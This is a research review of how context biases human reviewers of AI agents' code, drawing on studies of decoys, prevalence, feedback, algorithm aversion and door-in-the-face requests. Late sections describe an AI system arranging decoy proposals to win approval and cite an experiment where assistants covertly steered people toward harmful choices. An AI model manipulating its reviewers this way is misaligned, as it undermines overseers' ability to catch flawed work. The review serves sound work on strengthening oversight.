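The decoy effect can disappear when people have time to reconsider. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2024) paid people to make a quick choice that they could later revise. The effect first rose and then fell as people revised their choices, and it lasted only when the main options were equally good. Crosetto and Gaudeul conclude that people may rely on comparisons with the decoy as a shortcut, and replace them when they have the time and a reason to think further. Because the choices had a measurable best answer that people could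 work out given time, the results may not apply to choices that depend on taste.

### Which AI proposals could act as decoys?

Most obvious failures could not act as decoys, because they don't favour one of the remaining options over another. In the batch of eight code changes, the broken ones are worse than every acceptable one in every respect that matters. Under the counting model, each acceptable change gains a point for beating a broken one, so the order of the acceptable changes stays the same.

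A broken proposal can have one good feature and still not be a useful decoy. Suppose one version of the invoice program has excellent documentation but doesn't run. The fast version doesn't strictly dominate it, because the fast version's documentation is worse. But any developer would choose a program that runs over one that doesn't, so in practice the broken version loses to both alternatives.

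The broken version might still help a similar one if developers compare the two more often, because the model can give extra weight to more frequent comparisons. If a developer compares the broken version twice with the slow version it resembles and once with the fast one, the slow version leads by two points to one. The results on position make this plausible, but an obvious failure probably doesn't hold a developer's attention for long, and it might instead make the version it resembles look worse.

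The decoy effect also concerns which option people pick, not whether they would approve it. The slower copy might lead a developer to choose the slow version over the fast one without changing their opinion of whether either is good enough to use.

The effect depends on people noticing that one option is a worse copy of another, which is difficult with long outputs. Two versions of a program may differ in 40 places, some for the better and some for the worse. Two drafts of a report may make the same argument in a different order. A developer who reads both in full will rarely find that one is at least as good as the other in every respect, and won't be able to tell by skimming. Raw code and prose are therefore more like Frederick and colleagues' realistic options than like options described by a price and a quality rating.

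Review tools can change that by summarising each version on a card that shows, for example, its running time, the percentage of its code that the tests check and the number of lines changed. This turns a complicated choice into a small table of numbers, the format in which the decoy effect has been most reliable. The developer can then easily see that one version is slower than another and no better tested.

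The case that fits best is therefore a choice between several variants, at least two of which follow the same plan. Suppose an agent offers three variants of a fix for a slow web page. One stores earlier results, and the other two rewrite the database query, one visibly worse than the other. If the developer has to choose one, has no strong preference between the plans and sees the two rewritten queries side by side, the worse query may make them more likely to choose the better one over storing results. None of the experiments used code, so the gain of about ten points in product choices is only a rough guide.

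Even in this case, a decoy can raise or lower the number of false approvals, depending on whether it resembles a flawed plan or a sound one. Suppose that without the decoy, half of developers choose a sound plan and half choose a flawed one. If the decoy resembles the flawed plan and adds nine percentage points to its share, false approvals rise from 50% to 59%. If it resembles the sound plan and adds the same amount to that plan's share, false approvals fall to 41%.

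An inferior option could still make a similar one more attractive in practice if agents tend to produce more variants of the plans in which they make subtle mistakes. The display order would matter too, because a worse copy helps an option most when shown next to it. Anyone who controls what appears in the set can also use a decoy deliberately. Huber and colleagues imagined a shop that displays a $250 jacket to sell more of its $150 ones.

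Developers can run both plans, which gives them some protection that shoppers lack. The rise and fall that Crosetto and Gaudeul observed suggests that checking would reduce the effect when one plan is measurably better. The effect is most likely to persist when both plans do equally well on the developer's tests but one has a defect those tests can't detect.

### What side-by-side review can expose

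Seeing options together can introduce bias, but it can also reveal a defect that people miss when they see an option alone. The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied this by comparing *joint evaluation*, in which people see several options together, with *separate evaluation*, in which each person sees only one.

In a 1996 experiment, Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger one. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 compared with $19.

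Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by its cover. People who see both notice that one has half as many entries, and they care more about entries than about the cover.

Hsee found the same reversal with two job candidates, one who had written many more programs in an unfamiliar programming language and one who had much better grades. People who saw both candidates offered more money to the experienced programmer. When each person saw only one candidate, the one with better grades received higher offers. People could judge grades without a comparison, but they did not know how many programs a good candidate should have written.

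The missing check in the payment change is a defect of this kind. A developer reviewing the change alone can easily overlook the missing line and may judge the code by its tidy layout and clear names, as people judged the dictionary by its cover. If a version that keeps the check is shown alongside, the developer can see the difference and ask whether it matters. Side-by-side review could then help the developer tell sound changes from defective ones, rather than just make them stricter or more lenient.

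Comparing options side by side can also prevent unfair rejections. In a 1998 experiment by Hsee, people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery at $33. Others valued a larger set at $23 because it included nine broken pieces, even though it also contained the same 24 pieces and seven more intact ones. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one, $32 against $30. Similarly, a developer might reject a useful change because it comes with clumsy extras, and see its value only when it is shown next to a version that does less.

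But the comparison helps reveal a flaw only if at least one version avoids it. If an agent writes four versions of the payment change and all four omit the check for negative payments, the developer will see no difference to investigate. The versions may instead differ in length or style, and joint evaluation draws attention to those differences too. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later described a *distinction bias*, in which people comparing options side by side give too much weight to differences that will matter little once they have chosen one. A developer who picks the most elegant of the four versions may feel they chose carefully, even though all four accept negative payments.

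## Does a queue full of bad items lower the standard?

A queue full of bad items can lower the standard, at least when reviewers have to decide how bad is too bad without being told whether they were right. When they have to find hidden defects, many bad items may instead make them more willing to reject. Both effects would come from *prevalence*, the share of items in a queue that are bad, whereas the effects in interviews and product choices mostly came from one neighbour or a few options.

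### Starting with a run of irrelevant documents

Developers of search engines pay people to judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, and usually most are not. *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (Qarout, Checco and Demartini, 2016) tested whether this imbalance affects the judgements. The researchers had 20 online workers judge each of six versions of a batch of 30 documents. Either 10% or 50% of the documents were relevant, and the relevant ones came first, last or mixed in with the rest. Trained assessors had already classified the documents, so the researchers could count the workers' mistakes.

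One measure was *precision*, the share of the documents a worker marked relevant that really were. When only 3 of the 30 documents (10%) were relevant, precision was highest if those 3 came first and lowest if they came last. Workers who began with the 27 irrelevant documents wrongly marked many documents relevant, which in a review queue would be false approvals. When half of the documents were relevant, order made no significant difference.

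The researchers concluded that the long run of irrelevant documents had biased the workers' idea of relevance. But the same workers also found few of the relevant documents, and a lower threshold alone would have led them to accept more documents of both kinds. So it seems more likely that they were worse at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones, although the differences in how many relevant documents workers found could be due to chance. The relevant documents also came at the very end, when some workers may have stopped reading carefully.

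Another explanation is that these workers didn't know what they were looking for. They made all their false positives before they had seen any relevant documents, whereas workers who started with three relevant ones could compare the rest with those. An experienced developer already knows what good code looks like, so a bad start should matter less.

The study is also very small. It used only one topic. When a batch has only three relevant documents, a few decisions can change precision a lot. A worker who finds two of the three has a precision of 50% after two false positives and 25% after six. Only one of the six tests gave a significant result, with a p-value of 0.007 against a cut-off of 0.008. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

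An earlier experiment gives some support to the idea that bad items lower the standard. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, studied *threshold priming*, in which the first items people see set the threshold they apply to later ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, report that people who started with low-relevance documents rated later documents more highly than people who started with moderately or highly relevant ones. They found a similar tendency in several language models.

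The comparison with moderately relevant documents suggests that the difference doesn't depend on outstanding early documents making later ones look poor. But the participants gave ratings, so the result doesn't show that people would approve documents they would otherwise have rejected.

### What crowd workers do after each answer

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether the previous answer influenced the next in several sets of labels from online workers. They used an equation much like the one Chen, Moskowitz and Shue fitted to asylum decisions. They also controlled for the correct answer, usually an expert's, so any remaining influence of the previous answer reflected mistakes.

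Workers tended to alternate their answers in two tasks with only two possible answers. In the first, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, which of two events happened first. Based on the estimates for workers who were right at least 60% of the time, a worker who is evenly torn between the answers is about 4 percentage points less likely to give an answer in the first task, and 14 points less likely in the second, if it was also their previous answer.

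Mathur and colleagues consider both contrast and the gambler's fallacy as explanations. The gambler's fallacy seems more likely, because neither task asks people to judge quality. An event that happened first is not better than one that happened second, so one item can do little to make the next look better or worse by comparison.

The pattern reversed when workers rated translations on a 100-point slider. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a low-scoring translation than after a high-scoring one, an assimilation effect. Among reliable workers, the effect was about a third as large in the last third of a 100-sentence batch as in the first third, perhaps because they had grown used to the scale.

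Stewart and colleagues noted the same difference between two-way choices and numerical answers when people judged tones. A developer who approves or rejects code may therefore be influenced in the opposite direction from one who scores it.

Adding more workers did little to remove the bias in the translation scores. The gap was still 0.12 standard deviations after the researchers averaged 15 workers' scores, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that the errors tend to cancel out, but this does not help when only one person reviews each change.

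In later work on annotation, Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found that annotators' judgements changed with the order of the items (*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*). Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, interviewed annotators who had rated texts for subjectivity. One felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had perhaps started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This is one person's impression, but it describes how a run of similar items might shift a reviewer's standard without the reviewer intending it.

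### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that prevalence can change a standard. In one of its seven studies, 84 students acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to class each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one unethical proposal, researchers would ask volunteers to lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, they would give volunteers a plant and say that it relieved itching, when it would actually cause itching.

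A third of the first 96 proposals were unethical. For half of the students, this share then fell in steps to about 4%, and they started to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. The other students continued to see the same mix, and their treatment of ambiguous proposals did not change. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people extend a concept to milder cases as clear ones become rare. Range-frequency theory predicts the same shift, because an ambiguous proposal ranks closer to the worst when there are fewer unethical ones.

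The effect was hard to prevent. In other studies, students saw hundreds of dots that ranged from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, the students called more of the in-between dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to judge the same colour the same way throughout. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants made the effect about 30% smaller on the researchers' statistical measure.

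If people widen their idea of "bad" when clear cases become rare, they may narrow it when clear cases are plentiful. In the batch of eight, three broken changes might lead the developer to reject only code that does not run and to treat a missing safety check as minor. The developer would then approve more flawed items, as the hypothesis predicts.

Levari and colleagues tested an increase in prevalence, but only with dots. In their study of 22 students, those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% came to call fewer of the in-between dots blue. It is reasonable to guess that people also become more tolerant of questionable proposals as terrible ones become common, but this experiment does not settle that.

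The studies also measured how standards shifted when prevalence changed during a session. If an agent always produces the same share of broken code, a developer's standard may stay constant, as it did for the students who kept seeing a third of each kind. Ethical questions and shades of blue have no agreed answers, so the researchers could not say which standard was better or measure discrimination in the usual way.

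The studies also do not separate the effect of the queue's overall mix from the effect of the previous proposal. When unethical proposals become rare, the previous proposal is also less likely to be unethical. Part of the change could therefore be ordinary contrast with the previous proposal, repeated throughout the queue. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to compare ambiguous proposals that follow the same kind of proposal in queues with different mixes.

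### When rare targets are easy to miss

Research on visual search suggests the opposite. Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and radiologists look for tumours in scans. In both jobs, the thing they are looking for, the *target*, is usually absent. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in visual search experiments in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The images were no harder to judge when targets were rare.

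*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Prevalence had no consistent effect on how well people told targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, perhaps because journals were less likely to publish small studies with weak results, so the average may be too high.

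People who search for rare targets may also give up sooner. In a leading account of the effect, which Caruso and colleagues describe, people use one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long to keep looking. Mind wandering may also cause misses, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to it in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

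In code review, the target is a reason to reject. A developer who rarely finds one may need more convincing before rejecting a change, or may stop reading sooner. On this evidence, the same flawed item should be more likely to be approved when most of the queue is sound.

### Opposite advice about obvious failures

The two findings imply different outcomes if software removes obvious failures before a person sees the queue. In the batch of eight, the three broken changes and the payment change deserve rejection. After a filter removes the broken ones, only the payment change deserves rejection among the remaining five, so the prevalence of bad changes falls from 50% to 20%.

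| | Concept change | Low-prevalence effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Decide whether a borderline item counts as bad | Find a target that may be hidden |
| What people do when bad items become rare | Call more borderline items bad | Miss more of the bad items |
| Predicted result of filtering out obvious failures | Fewer false approvals | More false approvals |
| Role of feedback | Appears mainly without it | Stronger with feedback after every decision |

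Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how large the low-prevalence effect could be in this batch. The reviewer in the earlier example, who expected half of the items to be bad, approved 23% of flawed items and 77% of sound ones. If the same reviewer expects only 20% to be bad, the approval threshold falls from 0.75 to −0.17, and the reviewer approves 57% of flawed items and 95% of sound ones.

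However, the reviewer should not apply the 50% figure to every change in the unfiltered batch. The broken changes are easy to recognise, and once the reviewer has set them aside, one of the five remaining changes is flawed, just as in the filtered batch. A reviewer who considered the plausible changes separately would use the same threshold in both queues, so the obvious failures would not make them more likely to catch the flawed one.

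Some evidence suggests that common targets don't make people better at finding rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Adding common targets didn't increase detection of the rare ones, and neither did having people look for several categories of target, some common and some rare. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of trials that had many targets and gave feedback, which also increased false alarms.

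A broken program and a missing safety check are arguably different categories of target. If so, leaving broken changes in the queue probably does little to help a developer find the missing check. This makes the low-prevalence effect a weaker argument for keeping obvious failures.

### What happens when people learn they were wrong

Differences in feedback explain much of the disagreement. Participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments did not learn whether their answers were right, whereas participants in many search experiments are told after every trial. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had the same people judge whether dots were blue or purple, with and without feedback. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through.

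Without feedback, people called more of the in-between dots blue once blue dots were rare, as in the earlier study, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either case. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, produced similar results, except that the shift without feedback disappeared when people had done the task with feedback first.

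The researchers attribute this to people monitoring different things in the two situations. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 20% of bad items and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 items are bad, the reviewer wrongly approves 10 and wrongly rejects 10. If only 10 are bad, the reviewer wrongly approves 2 and wrongly rejects 18. With feedback, the reviewer sees that nearly all the mistakes are rejections of sound items, and starts to approve more.

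Without feedback, the reviewer can notice only that they are rejecting fewer items, 26 instead of 50. They may think they have become too lenient and start to reject more. This resembles the quota mechanism, since the reviewer is trying to restore a familiar balance between the two answers.

Developers usually get little prompt feedback on plausible changes. They may discover a defect weeks after approving a change, and they may never find out that a change they rejected was sound. But when a change obviously fails, they know at once that they were right to reject it. Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of partial feedback like this are unknown.

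Concept change may also be weaker in realistic work than with coloured dots. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, as the share of bad changes does when a filter removes the three broken ones. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals' threshold moved less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold shifted significantly.

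A much larger study had a similar result. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people judged whether images of skin lesions showed cancer, in blocks of 80. In each block, either 50% or 20% of the lesions were cancerous. People needed stronger evidence to call a lesion cancerous in the 20% blocks than in the 50% blocks, but only if they received feedback.

Wolfe also found that after a block with feedback, people carried some of their new threshold into the next block. The delay between blocks, sometimes more than a day, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. So a morning spent rejecting broken code may not change a developer's standard in the afternoon, unless the developer has learned which of the morning's decisions were right.

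Knowing the prevalence can have the same effect as feedback. In their paper on blood cells, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which people received no feedback on their answers, but the researchers told them the share of abnormal cells before each block. When abnormal cells were known to be rare, participants became more reluctant to report them. A review tool that displays the message "a filter has already removed the bad changes" could therefore make developers more willing to approve what is left, even if the filter catches only code that does not run.

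### Borderline flaws and hidden ones

Feedback does not explain everything, and the kind of judgement probably matters too. In visual search, withholding feedback tends to shrink the low-prevalence effect without reversing it, and Caruso and colleagues note that concept change has not appeared reliably in search tasks.

A gun in a suitcase may be hard to find, but everyone who sees it agrees that it is a gun. With an ethically doubtful proposal, the reader can see all of it, but it is hard to decide whether it is bad enough to reject. People can stretch their idea of "unethical" much more easily than their idea of a gun. This difference is not a complete explanation, though, because the dots in Lyu and colleagues' experiment were borderline and in plain view, and feedback still produced the low-prevalence effect.

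Code can have both borderline and hidden flaws. Clumsy variable names and repeated code are borderline flaws, because developers notice them but disagree about whether they justify a rejection. The missing check in the payment change is a hidden flaw. Almost any developer who noticed that the program now accepts negative amounts would reject the change, so the risk is that reviewers miss it.

Filtering out broken changes could therefore affect the two differently. It might make the developer stricter about clumsy code, which is now the worst thing in the queue. It would do less to change the verdict on a missing check, because a stricter standard doesn't help with a defect the developer hasn't noticed. If the developer also comes to expect sound work and reads less carefully, the missing check becomes more likely to get through, even as the developer rejects more changes for style.

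## Should one bad output make the reviewer distrust the others?

One bad output should often make the reviewer distrust the others, because the changes in a batch of code usually come from one agent with one understanding of the task. If the agent has misread the request, the same mistake can affect everything it produces. Asylum applicants and job candidates are separate people, so one weak case reveals little about the next. A contrast effect would make the reviewer more lenient after an obvious failure, when the failure is often a reason to be stricter.

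### How much more suspicious?

Suppose an agent has either understood or misunderstood its task. If it has understood, 5% of its outputs are obvious failures, and 10% of its plausible outputs (those that look acceptable) are flawed. If it has misunderstood, the figures are 40% and 60%. Before seeing any output, the developer thinks the agent has an 80% chance of having understood. The chance that the next plausible output is flawed is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

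The first output turns out to be an obvious failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the agent has misunderstood:

(0.2 × 0.40) / (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 67%

The chance that the next plausible output is flawed rises to 0.33 × 10% + 0.67 × 60% = 43%. These figures apply before the developer opens the next output. If it looks acceptable, that is mild evidence that the agent has understood, and the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 17%, or from 43% to 38%.

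The code reviewer in the earlier signal detection example, who considers the two kinds of error equally bad, should respond by raising the approval threshold from −0.17 to 0.57. The table compares the results with and without this change.

| | Plausible outputs that are flawed | Plausible outputs approved | Approved outputs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 20% | 88% | 13% |
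| After it, same threshold | 43% | 79% | 31% |
| After it, higher threshold | 43% | 59% | 21% |

Even an unchanged approval rate would therefore be a mistake. To keep approving 88% of plausible outputs, the reviewer would have to lower the threshold for approval just when more of the outputs are flawed.

Suspicion makes the contrast hypothesis harder to test. If researchers assign an item's neighbours at random, an obvious failure among them carries no information about that item, so distrusting it is an error. But participants may still distrust it because doing so serves them well in ordinary work. If this cancelled out a contrast effect, the experiment would find no difference even though both reactions occurred.

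The right amount of suspicion depends on the kind of failure. The chance of a flaw rises to 43% because an agent that has misunderstood the task is eight times as likely to fail obviously as one that has understood it. If it were only twice as likely, the chance would rise to 27%, and if it were no more likely, the chance would stay at 20%. In the batch of eight, the change that nobody requested suggests the agent misread the task, while the change that does not run may contain only a typo.

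Several failures may also share a cause. If each of the three broken changes counted as separate evidence, the developer should put the chance that any given one of the other five is flawed at 56%, even after taking into account that all five look acceptable. If one missing software library broke all three, they would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single failure. If a filter removes the failures without any notice, the developer gets no warning from them.

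### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

People lose trust in a machine when they see its mistakes, sometimes more than they should. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that tested this. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done. Some began by watching a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

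People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster in every study. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even those who had watched the model beat a human forecaster were clearly less likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Distrusting the model cost people money, because its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own earned $1.38.

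Part of the lost trust was a reasonable correction. In the largest study, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen the model's predictions expected about 15. The true number was 6. Seeing the model's predictions made people's beliefs about it more accurate but also led them to make worse choices.

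An obvious failure might damage trust more than these ordinary errors did. Participants rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so such a mistake should surprise them. They also thought it was worse at learning from mistakes, so they might expect it to fail the same way again. But a developer who has seen coding agents fail many times has less trust to lose than someone using a statistical model for the first time.

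Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Developers can usually edit a proposed change before approving it, so they may keep relying on an agent that has just failed.

### Does the distrust reach the next verdict?

There is some evidence that one bad output does make people distrust the others. In two of the 2015 studies, people chose whether to bet on the model for only one forecast, straight after ten practice rounds, and those who had seen it err were still less likely to bet on it. Macnamara's *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* also cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's mistakes the more useful they thought the system was. If a failure makes an agent seem less useful, reviewers could therefore be less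 likely to pass its flawed items.

But betting on a forecaster is different from judging a piece of work. The participants chose a source before they saw its forecast, which is like deciding whether to use an agent at all, whereas a reviewer can read the change before deciding. The studies also compared people who had seen a run of forecasts, good and bad, with people who had seen none. They did not compare decisions made just after a bad forecast with decisions made just after a good one, so they can't show how a single failure affects the next decision. The timing of errors may also matter, and Beck and colleagues have studied how an AI tool's early accuracy affects the people who check its output.

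Trust in the agent and approval of its next change could move in opposite directions, as trust in politicians in general and trust in specific politicians did in Schwarz and Bless's work on scandals. A survey of trust after a bad batch would then give the wrong idea of how the developer's decisions had changed.

A reviewer who distrusts the other outputs could also check them more closely instead of raising the threshold for accepting them. A developer who suspects that the agent has misunderstood payments might test the payment change with a negative amount. This would help the developer tell good changes from bad ones, because the test exposes the missing check without making a sound change look worse. If the developer became warier of every change, they would also reject some of the four good ones.

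On balance, distrust probably weakens the contrast effect when outputs visibly share a source, but none of these studies measured the two together.

### Refusing a large request, then granting a smaller one

Other research suggests that refusing one request can make people more likely to agree to another. In the *door-in-the-face technique*, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated it in 1975 by asking students to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Of the students who heard only this request, 17% agreed, compared with 50% of those who had first refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years.

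Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cologne for *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). They approached 410 people and found almost the same pattern, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, which Genschow wrote for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

The typical effect is much smaller, though. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.14 across 89 comparisons of whether people said yes, and 0.08 across 53 comparisons of whether they did what was asked. If half of the people in an experiment agree overall, a correlation of 0.14 corresponds to a rise from 43% to 57%, and one of 0.08 to a rise from 46% to 54%.

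Cialdini's explanation is *reciprocal concession*. The requester seems to give something up by asking for less, and the other person feels obliged to give something in return. This would explain why the same person usually has to make both requests. In Cialdini's second experiment, 32% agreed when they heard only the small request, compared with about 11% when one person made the large request and another made the small one. That drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an increase.

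The main rival explanation is a contrast effect, in which two hours of work seems like very little after a request for two years. In *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) tried to separate the two explanations. They telephoned 77 students and asked for two hours of unpaid work at a mental health agency. When this was the only request, 29% agreed, compared with 76% when it followed a request for two years of weekly work.

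Students in two other groups refused one two-hour job and were then asked to do another. 79% agreed when the caller said the second job was easier for the student. When the caller instead said it was less advantageous to the caller, 40% agreed, which was not significantly more than 29%. So making the job easier for the student seemed to matter more than a sacrifice by the caller.

That favours contrast, but the groups had only about 20 students each, and the students who heard a single request were not told that the job was easy, so that remark alone may have persuaded the others. Contrast also does not easily explain why a change of requester removes the effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reviews the research on people and says the mechanism is still disputed after five decades.

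### Would people return a machine's concession?

Reciprocal concession can apply to a machine only if people feel they owe it something, and some people do seem to feel this. In *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which people who had worked with a helpful computer agent were more willing to help it afterwards.

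They then tried the door-in-the-face technique with a scripted humanoid robot. In a German shopping street, the robot asked 53 passersby to help international students for two hours a week for two years. If they refused, it asked them to help just once. It made only this smaller request to another 49 people. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments. It counts people who agreed to the large request as agreeing, because they would probably have accepted the small one too.

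| Experiment | Agreed to the large request | Agreed to either request | Agreed when asked only for the small favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, first experiment | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| Cialdini and colleagues, second experiment | 8% | 50% | 32% |
| Cialdini and colleagues, third experiment | 0% | 54% | 33% |
| Genschow and colleagues | 5% | 54% | 25% |
| Büttner and colleagues, with a robot | 25% | 42% | 51% |

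The robot's large request did not raise agreement, and the fall from 51% to 42% could be due to chance. But the experiment was a poor test of the technique, which needs a large request that almost everyone refuses. A quarter of people accepted this one, and several passersby said they had answered at random to test the speech recognition. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the technique doesn't work for a machine.

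The effect may also depend on how a machine responds to a refusal. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2020) found that it was smaller when the requester treated the refusal as acceptable and larger when the requester did not. A coding agent usually accepts a rejection without complaint, so the developer should feel less need to make up for it.

Even if people did respond to a machine's concessions with concessions of their own, an ordinary batch contains none. The agent finished all eight changes before the developer rejected any of them, so it didn't offer the payment change as a concession after a refusal. The developer also rejected the broken changes because they were bad, whereas Cialdini's students refused because they were being asked for too much. An obvious failure may be closer to what Jordan calls an excessive or illegitimate opening request, which can make people less willing to agree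 to the second request than if they had heard it alone.

The technique fits better when an agent responds to a rejection. Suppose the agent proposes rewriting the whole payment system, the developer refuses, and the agent then offers to tidy one function. The second proposal is smaller, follows immediately and comes from the same source. The developer might approve it because it seems modest, without checking whether the tidied function still rejects negative amounts.

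### When the system shapes the menu

People who use the door-in-the-face technique choose their first request for its effect on the second. An AI system that decides which proposals to offer, and in what order, could influence a reviewer in a similar way, even if nobody intends it to. If a company trains an agent to get its proposals approved, and reviewers approve more when some alternatives are poor, training could favour batches that include poor alternatives.

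AI systems can move people's choices by other means. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant was neutral. The other two had instructions to steer people covertly towards a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

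In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking to either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 36% according to the paper's abstract and 28% according to its results. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of tactics made little difference, so a hidden goal was enough to produce the effect. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant described it as helpful.

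Sabour and colleagues did not test batches. They fixed the four options in advance, so the assistants could change what people thought of an option but could not add a worse one for comparison.

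## What have studies of people reviewing AI output found?

The two studies closest to this question found no sign that bad AI outputs make people more lenient towards later ones. However, neither used obvious failures, and both could have missed an effect that lasted only one item. Other research on AI review shows that people miss more errors when they are tired, hurried or used to approving, regardless of how good the neighbouring items are.

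### Three wrong suggestions at the start

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one at a time, each with a suggested figure, and marked each suggestion right or wrong. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

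The same three tables always came first. Half of the participants saw right suggestions for all of them, and the other half saw wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven tables in random order, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. Only these seven counted towards the results.

Beck and colleagues found that starting with three wrong suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people judged later ones. If rejecting those three had made people more lenient, they should have accepted more of the later wrong suggestions. If it had made them distrust the AI, they should have accepted fewer of those and rejected more of the right ones. They did reject slightly more right suggestions, which hints at distrust but could be chance.

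Each group judged about 5,600 wrong suggestions, so a lasting shift of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up, but a brief one might not have. If the early errors made people 7 points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion on the next table only, the average across all seven tables would rise by just 1 point. The software did not record the order of the tables, so the researchers could not examine the fourth one separately.

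Distrust and leniency could also have cancelled each other out. The wrong suggestions were ordinary mistakes that many people overlooked, and someone who overlooked the errors in the first three tables would not have known there were bad items to react to. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions.

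Making it more work to reject a suggestion had a clearer effect. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion wrong. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore seems to have made people readier to accept suggestions without making them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

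Code reviewers face a similar imbalance, because they can approve a change with one click but usually have to explain a rejection. The explanation is short when the code does not run, but longer when a payment function has lost a safety check. The effort of explaining may therefore discourage reviewers from rejecting code with less obvious flaws more than it discourages them from rejecting code that plainly fails.

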